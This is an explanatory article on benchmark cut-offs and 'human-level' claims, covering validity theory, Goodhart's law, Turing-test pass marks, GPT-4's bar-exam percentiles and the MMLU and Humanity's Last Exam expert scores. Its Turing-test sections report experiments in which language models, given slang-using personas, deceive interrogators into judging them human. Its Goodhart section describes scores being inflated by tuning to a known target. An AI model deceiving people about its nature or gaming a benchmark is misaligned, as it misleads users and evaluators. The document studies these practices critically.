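# Benchmark cut-offs and claims of human parity

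## What a cut-off says about people, and how it can fail

A benchmark is a standard test for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a dataset (a fixed collection of questions or tasks) together with a metric (a rule for turning a system's answers into a single number). Researchers use these numbers mainly to rank systems. People also use them to compare systems with humans, often by choosing a cut-off score and calling every result at or above it "human-level" or "expert-level".

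Professional testers, who set pass marks for schools and licensing boards, call a cut-off a cut score. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), an American professional body, defines it as a point on a scale such that people report, interpret or act on scores at or above it differently from scores below it. Under this broad definition, someone still has to decide what a cut-off of, say, 80 means.

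To call a system "human-level" is to claim human parity, meaning that the system does a particular task as well as a particular group of people. The claim can't be checked unless the system, task and group are all specified. "The model has reached human level in medicine" doesn't specify whether the group is first-year students, consultants or members of the public. It barely specifies the task either, since doctors examine patients as well as answer questions about them. Many problems with cut-offs start with the comparison group, which is called the reference population.

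A norm-referenced interpretation of a score compares it with other people's scores. Ohio University's *Assessment Glossary*, which reprints NCME's terms, requires the comparison to be with "a specified reference population". A criterion-referenced interpretation describes what someone with that score can do, regardless of how others scored. A driving examiner wants to know whether the candidate can turn across traffic safely, and learning that she does it better than 60% of other learners doesn't help much.

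NCME counts comparison with a cut score as criterion-referenced, but "human-level" cut-offs don't fit neatly into that category. They work like the pass mark on a driving test, but their label implies a comparison with people. A reader can easily conclude that a system can do a job when the evidence shows only that it outscored some people on a quiz, or when nobody tested any people at all.

### One score and three groups of people

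Suppose a system scores 80 out of 100 on a test of a professional subject, and researchers have given the same test to three groups. The figures are invented, and the percentiles assume each group's scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve.

| Reference population | Mean score | Standard deviation | Where 80 falls | Percentile of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 60 | 10 | 2 standard deviations above the mean | about 98th |
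| Graduates in the subject | 75 | 10 | 0.5 above | about 69th |
| Practising specialists | 88 | 6 | 1.33 below | about 9th |

The calculation is the same each time: subtract the group's mean from 80, divide by the standard deviation, and look up what share of a normal curve lies below the result. For the specialists that is (80 − 88) / 6, or −1.33, and about 9% of the curve lies below it. (The normal curve can't be quite right for this group, as it would put about 2% of them above the maximum score of 100. With real data one would count people instead of using the formula.)

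The system and its answers are the same in all three rows, yet it beats nearly all adults and loses to about nine specialists in ten. A "human-level" cut-off of 80, set in advance, would have been very demanding or very lax depending on which group it referred to, and a reader couldn't tell which from the number alone. A cut-off of "better than 90% of people" has the same problem, because it would fall at about 73 for the first group, 88 for the second and 96 for the third.

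Real benchmarks show gaps of this size. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be hard to answer by searching the web. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) reports that experts in the relevant field got 65% right and that non-experts with unrestricted internet access got 34%, where guessing would give 25%. A system that scores 50% is well above human level if compared with the non-experts, and well below it if compared with the experts.

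The California State Personnel Board's *Selection Manual Appendix F*, a guide for people who run hiring exams, warns that the validity of a norm-referenced interpretation depends partly on whether the reference group is appropriate, and that the norms must come from a large enough representative sample. These requirements are separate, so a careful survey of all adults is still the wrong comparison for a claim about surgeons, and five surgeons from one hospital are too few even though they are the right kind of people.

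### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Testing theorists would object to asking whether 80 is a valid cut-off without specifying how the scores will be interpreted and used. Their main reference work is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education, and last revised in 2014. Its opening chapter, *Validity*, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of scores for a given use, and calls the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. In its example, evidence that mathematics test scores are a sound basis for placing pupils in next year's course does not make them a sound basis for evaluating the pupils' teachers.

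Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, recommends writing the claim out as an argument, step by step, and then checking each step. More ambitious claims need more support, and they also tend to be more useful, which is presumably why people are tempted to make them early. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework for educators, lists four inferences. Here they are for a system that gets 80 out of 100 on medical questions:

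1. Scoring: from the system's answers to the number 80. This fails if the answer key is wrong.
2. Generalisation: from these hundred questions to others of the same kind.
3. Extrapolation: from test questions to medical work.
4. Implication: from all of that to a decision, such as letting a clinic use the system without supervision.

The term "human-level" is persuasive mostly because of the third and fourth steps, but the published evidence often stops well short of them. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) reports that a team of 42 researchers reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% of the studies had used statistical methods to compare models. This is a weakness even at the second step, because without such methods a difference between two scores could be luck.

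The third step depends on the construct, which is the ability a test is meant to measure. A test can measure too little of its construct, or it can also measure things unrelated to it. The Oxford Internet Institute gives an example of each. A medical exam covers only a small part of what doctors do, so a good score doesn't show doctor-level expertise. On a logic puzzle that requires a complicated answer format, a system that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong will lose marks. About half of the benchmarks in the review were aimed at abstract ideas such as reasoning or harmlessness without clearly defining them, so one can't assess whether their scores match those abilities.

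Fodor objects to the World Economic Forum's inference that language models had exceeded human performance on various cognitive tasks because they had exceeded it on benchmarks for those tasks. The inference holds only if the benchmark is an unbiased and representative indicator of the whole task. He also reports that on GPQA, experts did about twice as well as non-experts on the easier questions and four times as well on the hardest ones, whereas models scored about the same on both. He takes this as a sign that the models were answering in some other way than people do, perhaps from superficial cues. That seems possible but far from established, as the questions that are hard for models might simply differ from those that are hard for people. Fodor was writing in February 2025, and his low opinion of what models could do is now dated, but his point about the inference doesn't depend on that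 opinion.

Raji and colleagues had described the same leap five years earlier. In their example, Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, argued in 2018 that artificial general intelligence was possible in the short term, partly on the basis of scores on ImageNet, which tests the labelling of photographs, and GLUE, a set of language exercises. Success at labelling photographs was weak evidence for that forecast.

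According to the chapter on validity, a test's developer and its user share the job of supplying the missing evidence, but a user who proposes an interpretation that the developer never supported must support it. This matters for "human-level" lines because many people who cite a benchmark did not build it. If a company or a ministry takes somebody else's test and draws an "expert-level" line at 80, it has to find the evidence about experts.

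Researchers disagree about how much the word "validity" should cover. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the current definition combines two incompatible concerns: whether a score means what people take it to mean, and whether they should use it for a given purpose. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the joint definition as a hard-won consensus. Who is right makes little difference to someone judging a cut-off, because both sides would want both questions answered. Kane includes both interpretation and use in validity but still insists that validating the first does not validate the second. For example, a system might be as good as the median radiologist at reading scans, but a hospital might still have good reasons not to let it work alone.

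Even a sound interpretation of a score may never reach readers after publication. *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity*, by O'Leary, Hattie and Griffin, points to evidence that people who receive test scores have difficulty understanding them as intended. The term "human-level" seems especially easy to misunderstand. A technical report may specify that the comparison was with twelve graduate students on one set of multiple-choice questions, but a headline that says only "human-level" omits those details.

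### Where Goodhart's law comes from

So far nobody has tried to beat the line. Once they do, another problem appears, and economists met it first.

Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968. *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) recounts that the Bank asked him to find out whether incomes and interest rates could be used to predict how much money people would want to hold. His results, published in 1970, suggested that they could, both for narrow money and for broad money, a wider total that includes interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred broad money as its main indicator. It also used the finding to argue for abolishing direct limits on bank lending, on the grounds that if the relationship was stable, interest rates alone would keep money under control.

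The limits ended in 1971. In 1972 and 1973, broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years of Goodhart estimating it. His explanation is that banks, now free to compete, bid so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. This raises total deposits without anyone producing or earning more. Narrow money still behaved as predicted. Similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and the worst failure was nearly always in the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

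Charles Goodhart joked in a footnote, at a 1975 conference in Sydney, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted first-person entry, Goodhart calls the law a throwaway line based on limited empirical observation. He acknowledges elsewhere that critics blamed the British episode on lax policy. The contrast between broad and narrow money is suggestive, but it was not an experiment. "Law" is therefore too strong, and the qualifier "tend to" in its wording matters. The entry also describes a second mechanism that people forget. Those who set a target often want to show that it has been met, so they may look away when they notice someone manipulating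 the result. A body that has announced a cut-off could be tempted to do the same.

Something similar happens when people are coached for a test. Fodor notes that when people practise the components of an IQ test, their scores rise but predict less about how they will do on other tasks. He expects the effect to be worse for language models, because developers can fit a model to a particular test much more thoroughly than a tutor can fit a pupil.

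### A misplaced line and a targeted line

A cut-off can be wrong on the day someone sets it, before any developer has heard of it, so Goodhart's law does not explain every bad cut-off.

A committee that has tested nobody might announce that 80 is expert level because it sounds high. Among the specialists described earlier, whose mean score is 88, that cut-off falls at the 9th percentile. It is a misplaced cut-off, and it lacks validity because no evidence supports interpreting a score of 80 as "as good as a specialist". A cut-off that is too low produces false passes, where systems clear it without having the ability, while one that is too high produces false fails, where systems have the ability but miss the cut-off.

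Now suppose a more careful committee tests a proper sample of specialists and puts the line at 88. At first it works, and systems that reach 88 also do specialist-quality work. Then 88 becomes something to announce. Developers train on similar questions, tune for the format and publish their best attempt. Scores climb past 88 while the work stays where it was. The specialists still average 88, so the line still describes the people correctly. What has broken is the connection between a system's score and its ability. This is a targeted cut-off, and this is Goodhart's law proper. (The law has several variants, with different remedies.)

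The remedies also differ. Researchers can fix a misplaced cut-off by testing people and moving it. When developers are aiming for a cut-off, raising it just gives them a new target, but fresh questions or evidence from outside the test can help.

The first failure makes the second harder to notice. Goodhart could see his relationship collapse because he had estimated it beforehand. The careful committee could notice a similar change because it knows what a score of 88 used to go with. The committee that guessed has no earlier relationship to compare with. If a system scores 82 against its cut-off of 80 and then does poor work, the committee can't tell from the score whether 80 was always too low or whether the system would get only 70 on questions it had no chance to prepare for. If the committee blames the cut-off and raises it to 88, another round of tuning may bring the score to 89 without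 improving the work, and the new cut-off would then look as if it had been checked.

The errors can hide each other. A cut-off that was guessed too high may still pass roughly the right systems for a while if preparation has inflated their scores. People then conclude that the cut-off works, until preparation improves a little more and systems that should fail start to pass.

### The order of the questions

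A cut-off that has become a target is hard to diagnose without knowing where it originally stood, so it makes sense to check first whether the number was derived from people's scores or copied from somewhere else. *Norms and Standardized Scores* quotes Standard 5.21 of the *Standards*, which calls for clear documentation of the rationale and procedures behind any cut score.

If there is no such record, whoever sets the cut-off must first decide which group of people the claim is about, test a sample of that group under conditions that make the comparison fair, and choose how to reduce the spread of human scores to a single figure. Deciding where to put the cut-off based on those results is a further judgement, for which testing bodies have developed formal methods. The next step is to check whether the system has really reached the cut-off or only scored near it by chance. Once developers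 know the cut-off, someone has to keep checking indefinitely that reaching it still indicates the ability.

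## Finding out where a cut-off came from

People often repeat a cut-off without its history. Someone who wants to rely on one can recover most of that history with four questions:

1. Who first stated the number?
2. What was it for? A forecast, a prize rule and a measured average can all end up quoted as a pass mark.
3. On whom did anyone measure it?
4. What was the scoring rule? The same verdicts can give different percentages, depending on what counts as a success and what happens to "don't know".

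A missing answer indicates which evidence to look for, though the cut-off may still be right. The 30% line in the Turing test comes from a famous paper, where it had a different purpose. The 90% that people quote as the expert score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions, is harder to trace.

### Turing's forecast

The mathematician Alan Turing described the "imitation game", now better known as the Turing test, in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden contestants, a person and a machine, and has to say which is which. The machine tries to mislead the interrogator, while the person tries to help.

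Turing also forecast, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of telling the two contestants apart correctly after five minutes of questions. That leaves at least a 30% chance of not telling them apart correctly, which is where the 30% line comes from. Turing was guessing how good computers would be by about the year 2000 and had not measured anyone's performance.

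The Stanford Encyclopedia separates this prediction from the test itself. Anyone running the test can adjust the percentage and the time limit, and the prediction just happened to use specific values. *Who are you?* (2026), which adapts the game to imitations of particular people, briefly makes the same distinction.

The 1950 paper does contain something closer to a criterion, but without a number. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, point out that Turing introduced the game with a man pretending to be a woman, then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often when a machine took the man's part. On this reading, which they take from the philosopher Jack Copeland, the pass mark is a human baseline, the rate at which men fool interrogators in the same game. Finding that rate requires running the game with people. If men fooled half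 the interrogators, a machine that fooled 30% of them would fail.

Temtsin and colleagues also quote Turing as saying in 1952 that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine passed. That fits badly with 30% being his pass mark, since his own forecast had machines reaching 30% by about 2000. It isn't conclusive, as he may have changed his mind or had a harder version of the game in view. (In 1952 he described a jury questioning a single contestant.)

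### How Eugene Goostman passed

In June 2014 the University of Reading held a Turing test competition at the Royal Society to mark sixty years since Turing's death. One entrant was Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. The organisers announced that it had passed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that 33% of judges were fooled. *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (Warwick and Shah, 2015), the organisers' defence of the result, attributes the pass to ten transcripts. If those ten were 33% of the verdicts, there were thirty in all. With so few verdicts, the 95% interval (roughly, the range of underlying rates that fit the result) runs from about 19% to 51%. If two of the ten verdicts had gone the other way, the score would have been 27% and there would have been no announcement.

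So the result was weak evidence about an "average interrogator" even if 30% was the right cut-off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the program PC Therapist had already fooled 50% of the judges in a small contest in 1991, and Cleverbot did better than that in 2011. If 30% is the pass mark and small trials count as evidence, the first pass came at least 23 years before Goostman.

Warwick and Shah concede that Turing's sentence reads more like a prediction than a rule. They use it anyway because it is the only place where he gave figures for the machine's performance, and they call it a clear hurdle. They infer from Turing's mention of a jury in 1952 that a test needs at least twelve judges but not hundreds. They told the judges beforehand that each pair contained one human and one machine. One of the judges who took Goostman for a human was an expert on robotics.

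This explains where the organisers got the number, but not why it should count as a pass. Turing's forecast doesn't become a criterion just because his papers contain no other figure, particularly if he had already given a criterion that required measuring people. The organisers followed Turing's text closely in other respects, and they were more modest about the result than much of the coverage. They insist that passing the test has nothing to do with human-level intelligence, although most readers would take their announcement as a claim of parity.

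The scoring rule matters as much as the number. Judges could mark each contestant as human, machine or "unsure". Warwick and Shah count "unsure" as a point for the machine, because the judge has not identified it correctly. At the same event Cleverbot sent one judge no replies at all, apparently because of a technical fault, and earned a point when the judge marked it "unsure". The organisers themselves note that a machine that is switched off could pass if three judges in ten were unsure about it. This follows from their decision about "unsure", though they treat it as a quirk of Turing's test. If judges had to name one contestant as the human, a silent machine would score only when a judge chose it over the person.

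The score sheet also let a judge mark both contestants as human, even though the judge knew one was a machine. A judge did this in one of the Goostman transcripts that the organisers print. A reader of "33% of judges fooled" would want to know how many of the ten verdicts marked both as human, how many were "unsure", and how many picked Goostman over the person.

Temtsin and colleagues, again following Copeland, suggest that judges made allowances for Goostman because it was presented as a 13-year-old writing in a foreign language. Odd answers that would have looked suspicious from an adult native speaker fitted that story. At best, the result shows how a chatbot compares with what judges expect of a foreign teenager.

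People still treat the forecast as a definition. In a forum thread on a later study, *Large language models pass the Turing test*, one commenter quotes it as the original test. Another is surprised that Turing "had defined the parameters so precisely" and concludes that AI must have passed. A third objects that by this definition ELIZA, a simple pattern-matching chatbot, would have passed in 1966, and someone asks for the study. No such study from 1966 exists, but recent experiments have used ELIZA as a comparison, and its scores come close to the cut-off.

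### One witness at a time

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used a two-player version of the game. It recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and assigned them at random to five groups. One group acted as human witnesses and was told to convince the interrogator that they were human. Each of the other four groups interrogated one kind of witness: a person, ELIZA, or one of two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each participant played once. After up to five minutes of text chat, the interrogator said whether the witness was a human or an AI.

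The researchers gave both language models a persona: a young person who wrote concisely, used slang, made occasional spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously. They also delayed the models' messages so they wouldn't arrive impossibly fast.

Interrogators judged real people to be human 67% of the time. The table compares the three programs with that rate and two other possible cut-offs.

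| Witness | Judged human | Against 30% | Against 50% | Against people's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 54% | above | slightly above | below |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | above | level | below |
| ELIZA | 22% | below | below | below |

Jones and Bergen call the 30% line arbitrary and doubt that Turing meant it as a definition of success. They use 50% instead, because at that rate interrogators do no better than chance at recognising the machine. GPT-4's 54% did not differ significantly from 50%, so they conclude that it passed. They include ELIZA to rule out the possibility that the interrogators were guessing. ELIZA got 22%, whereas guessing would have given it about 50% too.

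For a claim of human parity, though, the cut-off in this design is 67%, the rate at which interrogators judged real people to be human. An interrogator who sees one witness at a time can be generally trusting or generally suspicious. If every interrogator called every witness human, GPT-4 and ELIZA would both score 100% and clear the 50% cut-off, but so would real people, and the test would reveal nothing about the programs. If every interrogator called every witness a machine, real people would score 0%. The rate for real people reflects how willing these interrogators were to say "human", so a system that performs as people do should match it.

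GPT-4 missed that line by 13 points, which the study found to be a statistically significant difference. The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its data. If half the witnesses had been people and half GPT-4, the interrogators would have judged correctly about 56% or 57% of the time (the average of 67% and 46%), which is poor but better than chance.

The rate at which people pass as human can change, so a new study should not copy it from an earlier one. Jones and Bergen expect it to fall as people come to think more highly of AI, because an interrogator who believes that machines write well has more reason to suspect a person who does. In text, the rate has been fairly steady so far. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports an earlier public experiment in which people passed as human in 66% of games. GPT-4 with its best prompt passed in 49.7%, which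 Jones and Bergen described as short of the human baseline. *Who are you?* describes a far larger game of two-minute chats, in which over 1.5 million players identified bots correctly in 60% of games. The bots passed as human in the other 40%, which is above Turing's figure but below both chance and the usual human rate.

Speech gives a clearer example of why both rates are necessary. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified recorded spoken dialogues. They recognised 84% of the human-machine dialogues, so about 16% of those passed as human. They recognised about 70% of the human-human dialogues, so a speech system's 16% should be compared with 70% rather than 100%.

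### Why the line is 50% with three parties

In Turing's original format, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine in the same game and has to pick one as the human. The people's win rate, which serves as the human baseline, is therefore 100% minus the machine's, and the two are equal only at 50%. If the interrogator can't tell them apart, each side wins half the games. This holds however trusting or suspicious she is, because she can give only one "human" verdict per game.

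A score of 54% therefore also means different things in two-player and three-party tests. In the two-player study, GPT-4 scored 54% and was judged human less often than people were. In a three-party test, the same score would mean that interrogators chose the machine over the person slightly more often than not.

Jones and Bergen (2026) used this format in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, with 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific. They first released the five-minute results in 2025. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. After exclusions, they analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages in a little over four minutes. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

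| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% |

GPT-4.5 is another OpenAI model, and LLaMa-3.1-405B comes from Meta. The persona, much like the one in the two-player study, was a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. Models without the persona still received instructions to convince the interrogator they were human, along with background about the game and recent news. With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat people by a statistically significant margin in both groups. LLaMa beat them only among the Prolific participants. Without the persona, both models scored significantly below 50% among the undergraduates.

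Both columns have the same parity line, but their scores differ. Undergraduates may have done better because they could ask a witness about campus slang or lunch spots, though the researchers found that undergraduates had an advantage with nearly every strategy. Fixing the cut-off at 50% by design therefore doesn't determine which people the result is about.

Scores far above 50% complicate the idea of passing. An interrogator who always reversed her first judgement would have recognised GPT-4.5 with the persona in 73% of its games, so strictly speaking it was quite distinguishable from people. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem to strangers, and suggest the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. The human witnesses had no coaching, and the researchers allow that people might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they too had been told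 to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

Prolific participants picked ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, over a real person in 20 of 73 games, or 27%, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 39%. ELIZA may therefore meet the 2014 pass mark of 30% with this group, so the forum commenter was nearly right. Gullibility may explain only part of this result. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

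### Short talks and untrained judges

In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that fooling many people for five minutes doesn't show that a system could fool a trained judge for hours, and that the researchers set the bar artificially low. He credits the researcher Toby Ord with quickly pointing out that the paper's details made it less convincing. Marcus also objects to the persona, which he considers a trick much like Goostman's.

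Jones and Bergen have since partly answered the question of time by repeating the experiment with 205 Prolific participants and fifteen-minute conversations, which had a median of 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa won 56%, and ELIZA won 17%. In the five-minute games with Prolific participants, LLaMa had won 65% and ELIZA 27%, so the extra time may have helped people a little against both. Even so, participants did no better than chance against LLaMa or GPT-5. Fifteen minutes is well short of the hours that Marcus asks for, and Jones and Bergen agree that tests of an hour or more might be harder to pass.

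Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 three-party games with no time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and 36 of the 37 interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo, another OpenAI model, as the machine. They also ran 37 games of Turing's man-and-woman version to obtain the human baseline that they believe he intended, and the interrogators in those games were right 43% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo failed by a wide margin against that baseline. Because the 43% did not differ significantly from 50%, the team suggests using 50% in future to avoid running the second game. That seems reasonable as a convenience, but 37 games are too few to establish that the two rates are the same.

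The model's instructions seem to explain the result better than the lack of a time limit does. The Canterbury team told its model to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, while the San Diego persona called for slang. GPT-4o without a persona also did badly in San Diego. The computer games in the experiment without a time limit lasted about 14 minutes on average, but longer games were not significantly more likely to end in a correct identification, and LLaMa and GPT-5 held up for fifteen minutes elsewhere. The two experiments also differ in model, participants and duration, so this is a guess.

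Nobody has settled the objection about judges. Jones and Bergen found in 2023 that people were better at detecting language models if they knew more about them or had played more games. The later three-party studies found no consistent effect of knowledge or chatbot use. But those studies relied on participants' self-reports, and claiming to understand chatbots does not make someone a trained examiner. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology to see whether anyone can detect the models reliably.

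Judges' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy in these tests. Warwick and Shah report that an Oxford philosophy professor and his students took part in nine tests in 2008, then published an article saying it had been easy to tell the machines from the humans. They had identified the contestants correctly in five of the nine.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the transcripts contain clues that lay judges miss. The researchers gave automated judges 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games and asked them to pick the human in each pair. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these games. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, was right in 89%, and Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, in 78%. Against witnesses with a persona, accuracy fell to 40% for the human interrogators and 59% for Claude, but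 stayed about the same for GPTZero.

The best automated judges had an advantage. Hager and colleagues note that they are newer than the witness models and may have seen those models' output in training. GPTZero also scored only 59% against ELIZA, which any careful reader would catch, so it seems to detect the statistical patterns of language models and not machines in general. Still, a claim that a model is "indistinguishable from a human" needs to specify the judge. The three-party studies support a narrower claim, that with the right persona, these models are at least as likely as an ordinary person to convince a lay interrogator, within five to fifteen minutes, that they are human.

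A recent replication in Finnish shows that the scoring rule can still change the result. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games, which ended in 17 correct verdicts, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided. The score is the number of correct verdicts minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total. This gives 0.03, where zero means chance, and the model met the preregistered criterion. Under the 2014 rule, the three undecided verdicts would count in the machine's favour, raising its score from 44% to 53%. Both figures are above the 30% cut-off, but they fall on opposite sides of 50%. With only 36 games, judges could also have a real but modest ability to spot the machine and still score near chance.

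### The 90% expert score on Humanity's Last Exam

Accounts of HLE sometimes say that human experts score about 90% on it. This makes 90% look like an expert-level cut-off and any lower score by a model look like a measured gap between the model and a specialist.

The paper presenting the exam appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. Its main text says that high accuracy would show expert-level performance, but it doesn't support the 90% figure, because "high accuracy" isn't a number and the text reports no human score. Someone may still have measured it, since papers often put human results in their methods section or supplement, and another team could have tested people separately. Anyone who quotes the figure as a measurement should be able to say who sat the exam, how many people did, and where the results are.

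Anyone who cites an "expert score" for an exam that covers many subjects should be able to say what it means. It could be the average for specialists who each answer questions in their own field, or the score of one specialist who sits the whole exam. A physicist who gets most of the physics right may have no idea about the linguistics, so the first figure might be 90% when the second is 10%. A model normally answers every question, so using the first figure compares it with a large panel of people, not with any one expert.

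The fact that specialists write HLE's questions doesn't justify guessing that experts would score 90%, because a specialist who knows the answer to her own question may not know the answer to a colleague's. On GPQA, the science benchmark described earlier, experts in the relevant field got 65%. If experts also averaged 65% on HLE, a model that scored 70% would be ahead of the average expert, but anyone using the 90% figure would report it as 20 points behind. Without a documented human sample, HLE scores can show how models compare with each other, but not how far any of them is from an expert.

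## Choosing the people to compare with

Even when human results exist, someone has to decide whose results to use. In 2023 OpenAI put GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile of people who took the American bar exam, and a later re-analysis of the same score put it at about the 45th percentile of those who passed.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the model's results on many academic and professional exams, including a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which the report placed in the top 10% of test-takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, at about the 10th percentile. News outlets and legal scholars widely repeated the top-10% claim.

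In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) looked for the source of the percentile. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, publishes no percentiles for it. OpenAI explained how it calculated percentiles for most of the other exams but not for this one, and none of the score distributions it cited covers the bar exam. The closest thing to a method is a footnote in a draft paper by the team that ran the simulated exam, which mentions a percentile chart from a recent sitting, "generally available online".

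The most likely candidate is a chart from Illinois, which published percentiles for its own similar exam until 2019. On the chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. When Illinois held its February exam in 2021, 426 people were repeating it and 284 were taking it for the first time. The median score is about 264 on the February chart and about 282 in July, so GPT-4's 298 ranks much higher on the February chart. On the most recent July chart, it is at the 68th percentile.

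July candidates aren't all new either. About 23% of them nationally are repeating the exam, and on the multiple-choice half they average 16 points less than first-timers. Martínez therefore estimated where GPT-4 would fall among first-timers only, and then among first-timers who passed. Nobody publishes those distributions, so he built them from what was available:

1. First-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. The examiners scale the written half to match, so the average total should be about 287.6.
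2. If scores follow a normal curve, the pass mark and the share of people who fail give the spread. The formula is σ = (x − μ) / z, where x is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the point on a standard normal curve that has the failing share below it. Martínez used figures from New York, which has the most candidates, and his results imply a standard deviation of about 35.
3. GPT-4's score is (298 − 287.6) / 35, or 0.3 standard deviations above the mean. That is the 62nd percentile of first-timers.
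4. The commonest pass mark is 270, and about 31% of first-timers fall below it. Removing them leaves 69 people out of every 100. GPT-4 had beaten 62 of the 100, but 31 of those have gone, so it beats 31 of the remaining 69, or 45%.

(The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile for this last group, but its table and results section give the 45th, which is also what the arithmetic gives.)

| Reference population | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
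|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The written half of the bar exam, with its six essays and two practical tasks, is the part that looks most like a lawyer's work. On that half, GPT-4 outscored only about one in seven of the people who passed the exam.

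These estimates assume that scores follow a normal curve and that New York's spread applies to everyone. For the last row, Martínez also had to treat anyone who scored below 135 on one half as having failed the whole exam. He calls this implausible, but expects the errors on the two halves to balance out. Changing these assumptions could not plausibly bring the score back to the 90th percentile, because the February and July charts differ by 22 points without any of his assumptions.

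The score of 298 is itself less certain than it looks because of how the written answers were marked. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test and got almost the same result, with 75.6% of answers correct against the original 75.7%. But the lawyers who marked the written answers did not report using an official rubric or having trained as bar examiners, and they did not begin with blind marking. They compared GPT-4's answers with good answers published by Maryland, and nobody outside the state board seems to know what marks those answers received. An official examiner might have given GPT-4 more or less than the 140 out of 200 it received.

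The claim that GPT-4 passed the bar exam still holds up reasonably well, since its score of 298 is well above 270 and the pass mark doesn't depend on who else sat the exam. The percentile ranking fails because it compared GPT-4 with the wrong candidates. The technical report presented its percentiles as conservative, and they were in how they handled ties. For instance, GPT-4 got the top grade in a high-school biology exam, but the report put it at the 85th percentile because 15% of candidates get that grade. Handling ties this way doesn't correct for the wrong comparison group.

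The revised figures have since spread among researchers. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), which trains smaller models on bar exam questions, reports the 68th, 45th and 15th percentiles alongside the original claim.

If the claim is about lawyers, the bottom row of the table is the best comparison of the four, but it describes people who have just passed an exam after months of preparation, not a sample of practising lawyers. A tax lawyer with twenty years' experience might well score lower, having forgotten most of her criminal law. GPT-4 would then look better against experienced lawyers than against new ones, but that difference would reflect the exam's content more than GPT-4's ability. Martínez points out that the exam covers general law and not the law of any particular state, and that lawyers don't spend their days on multiple-choice questions.

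### The MMLU "expert" line

The human scores on the bar exam came from real candidates. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, has a well-known "expert" score of 89.8%, but no group of experts ever took the test.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in 2020 in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, tested one group of people, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers got 34.5% of the questions right, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers estimated that experts would get 89.8%. For questions from real exams with published results, they used the accuracy of a candidate at the 95th percentile, which is about 87% on the US medical licensing exam. For the rest, they made an educated guess.

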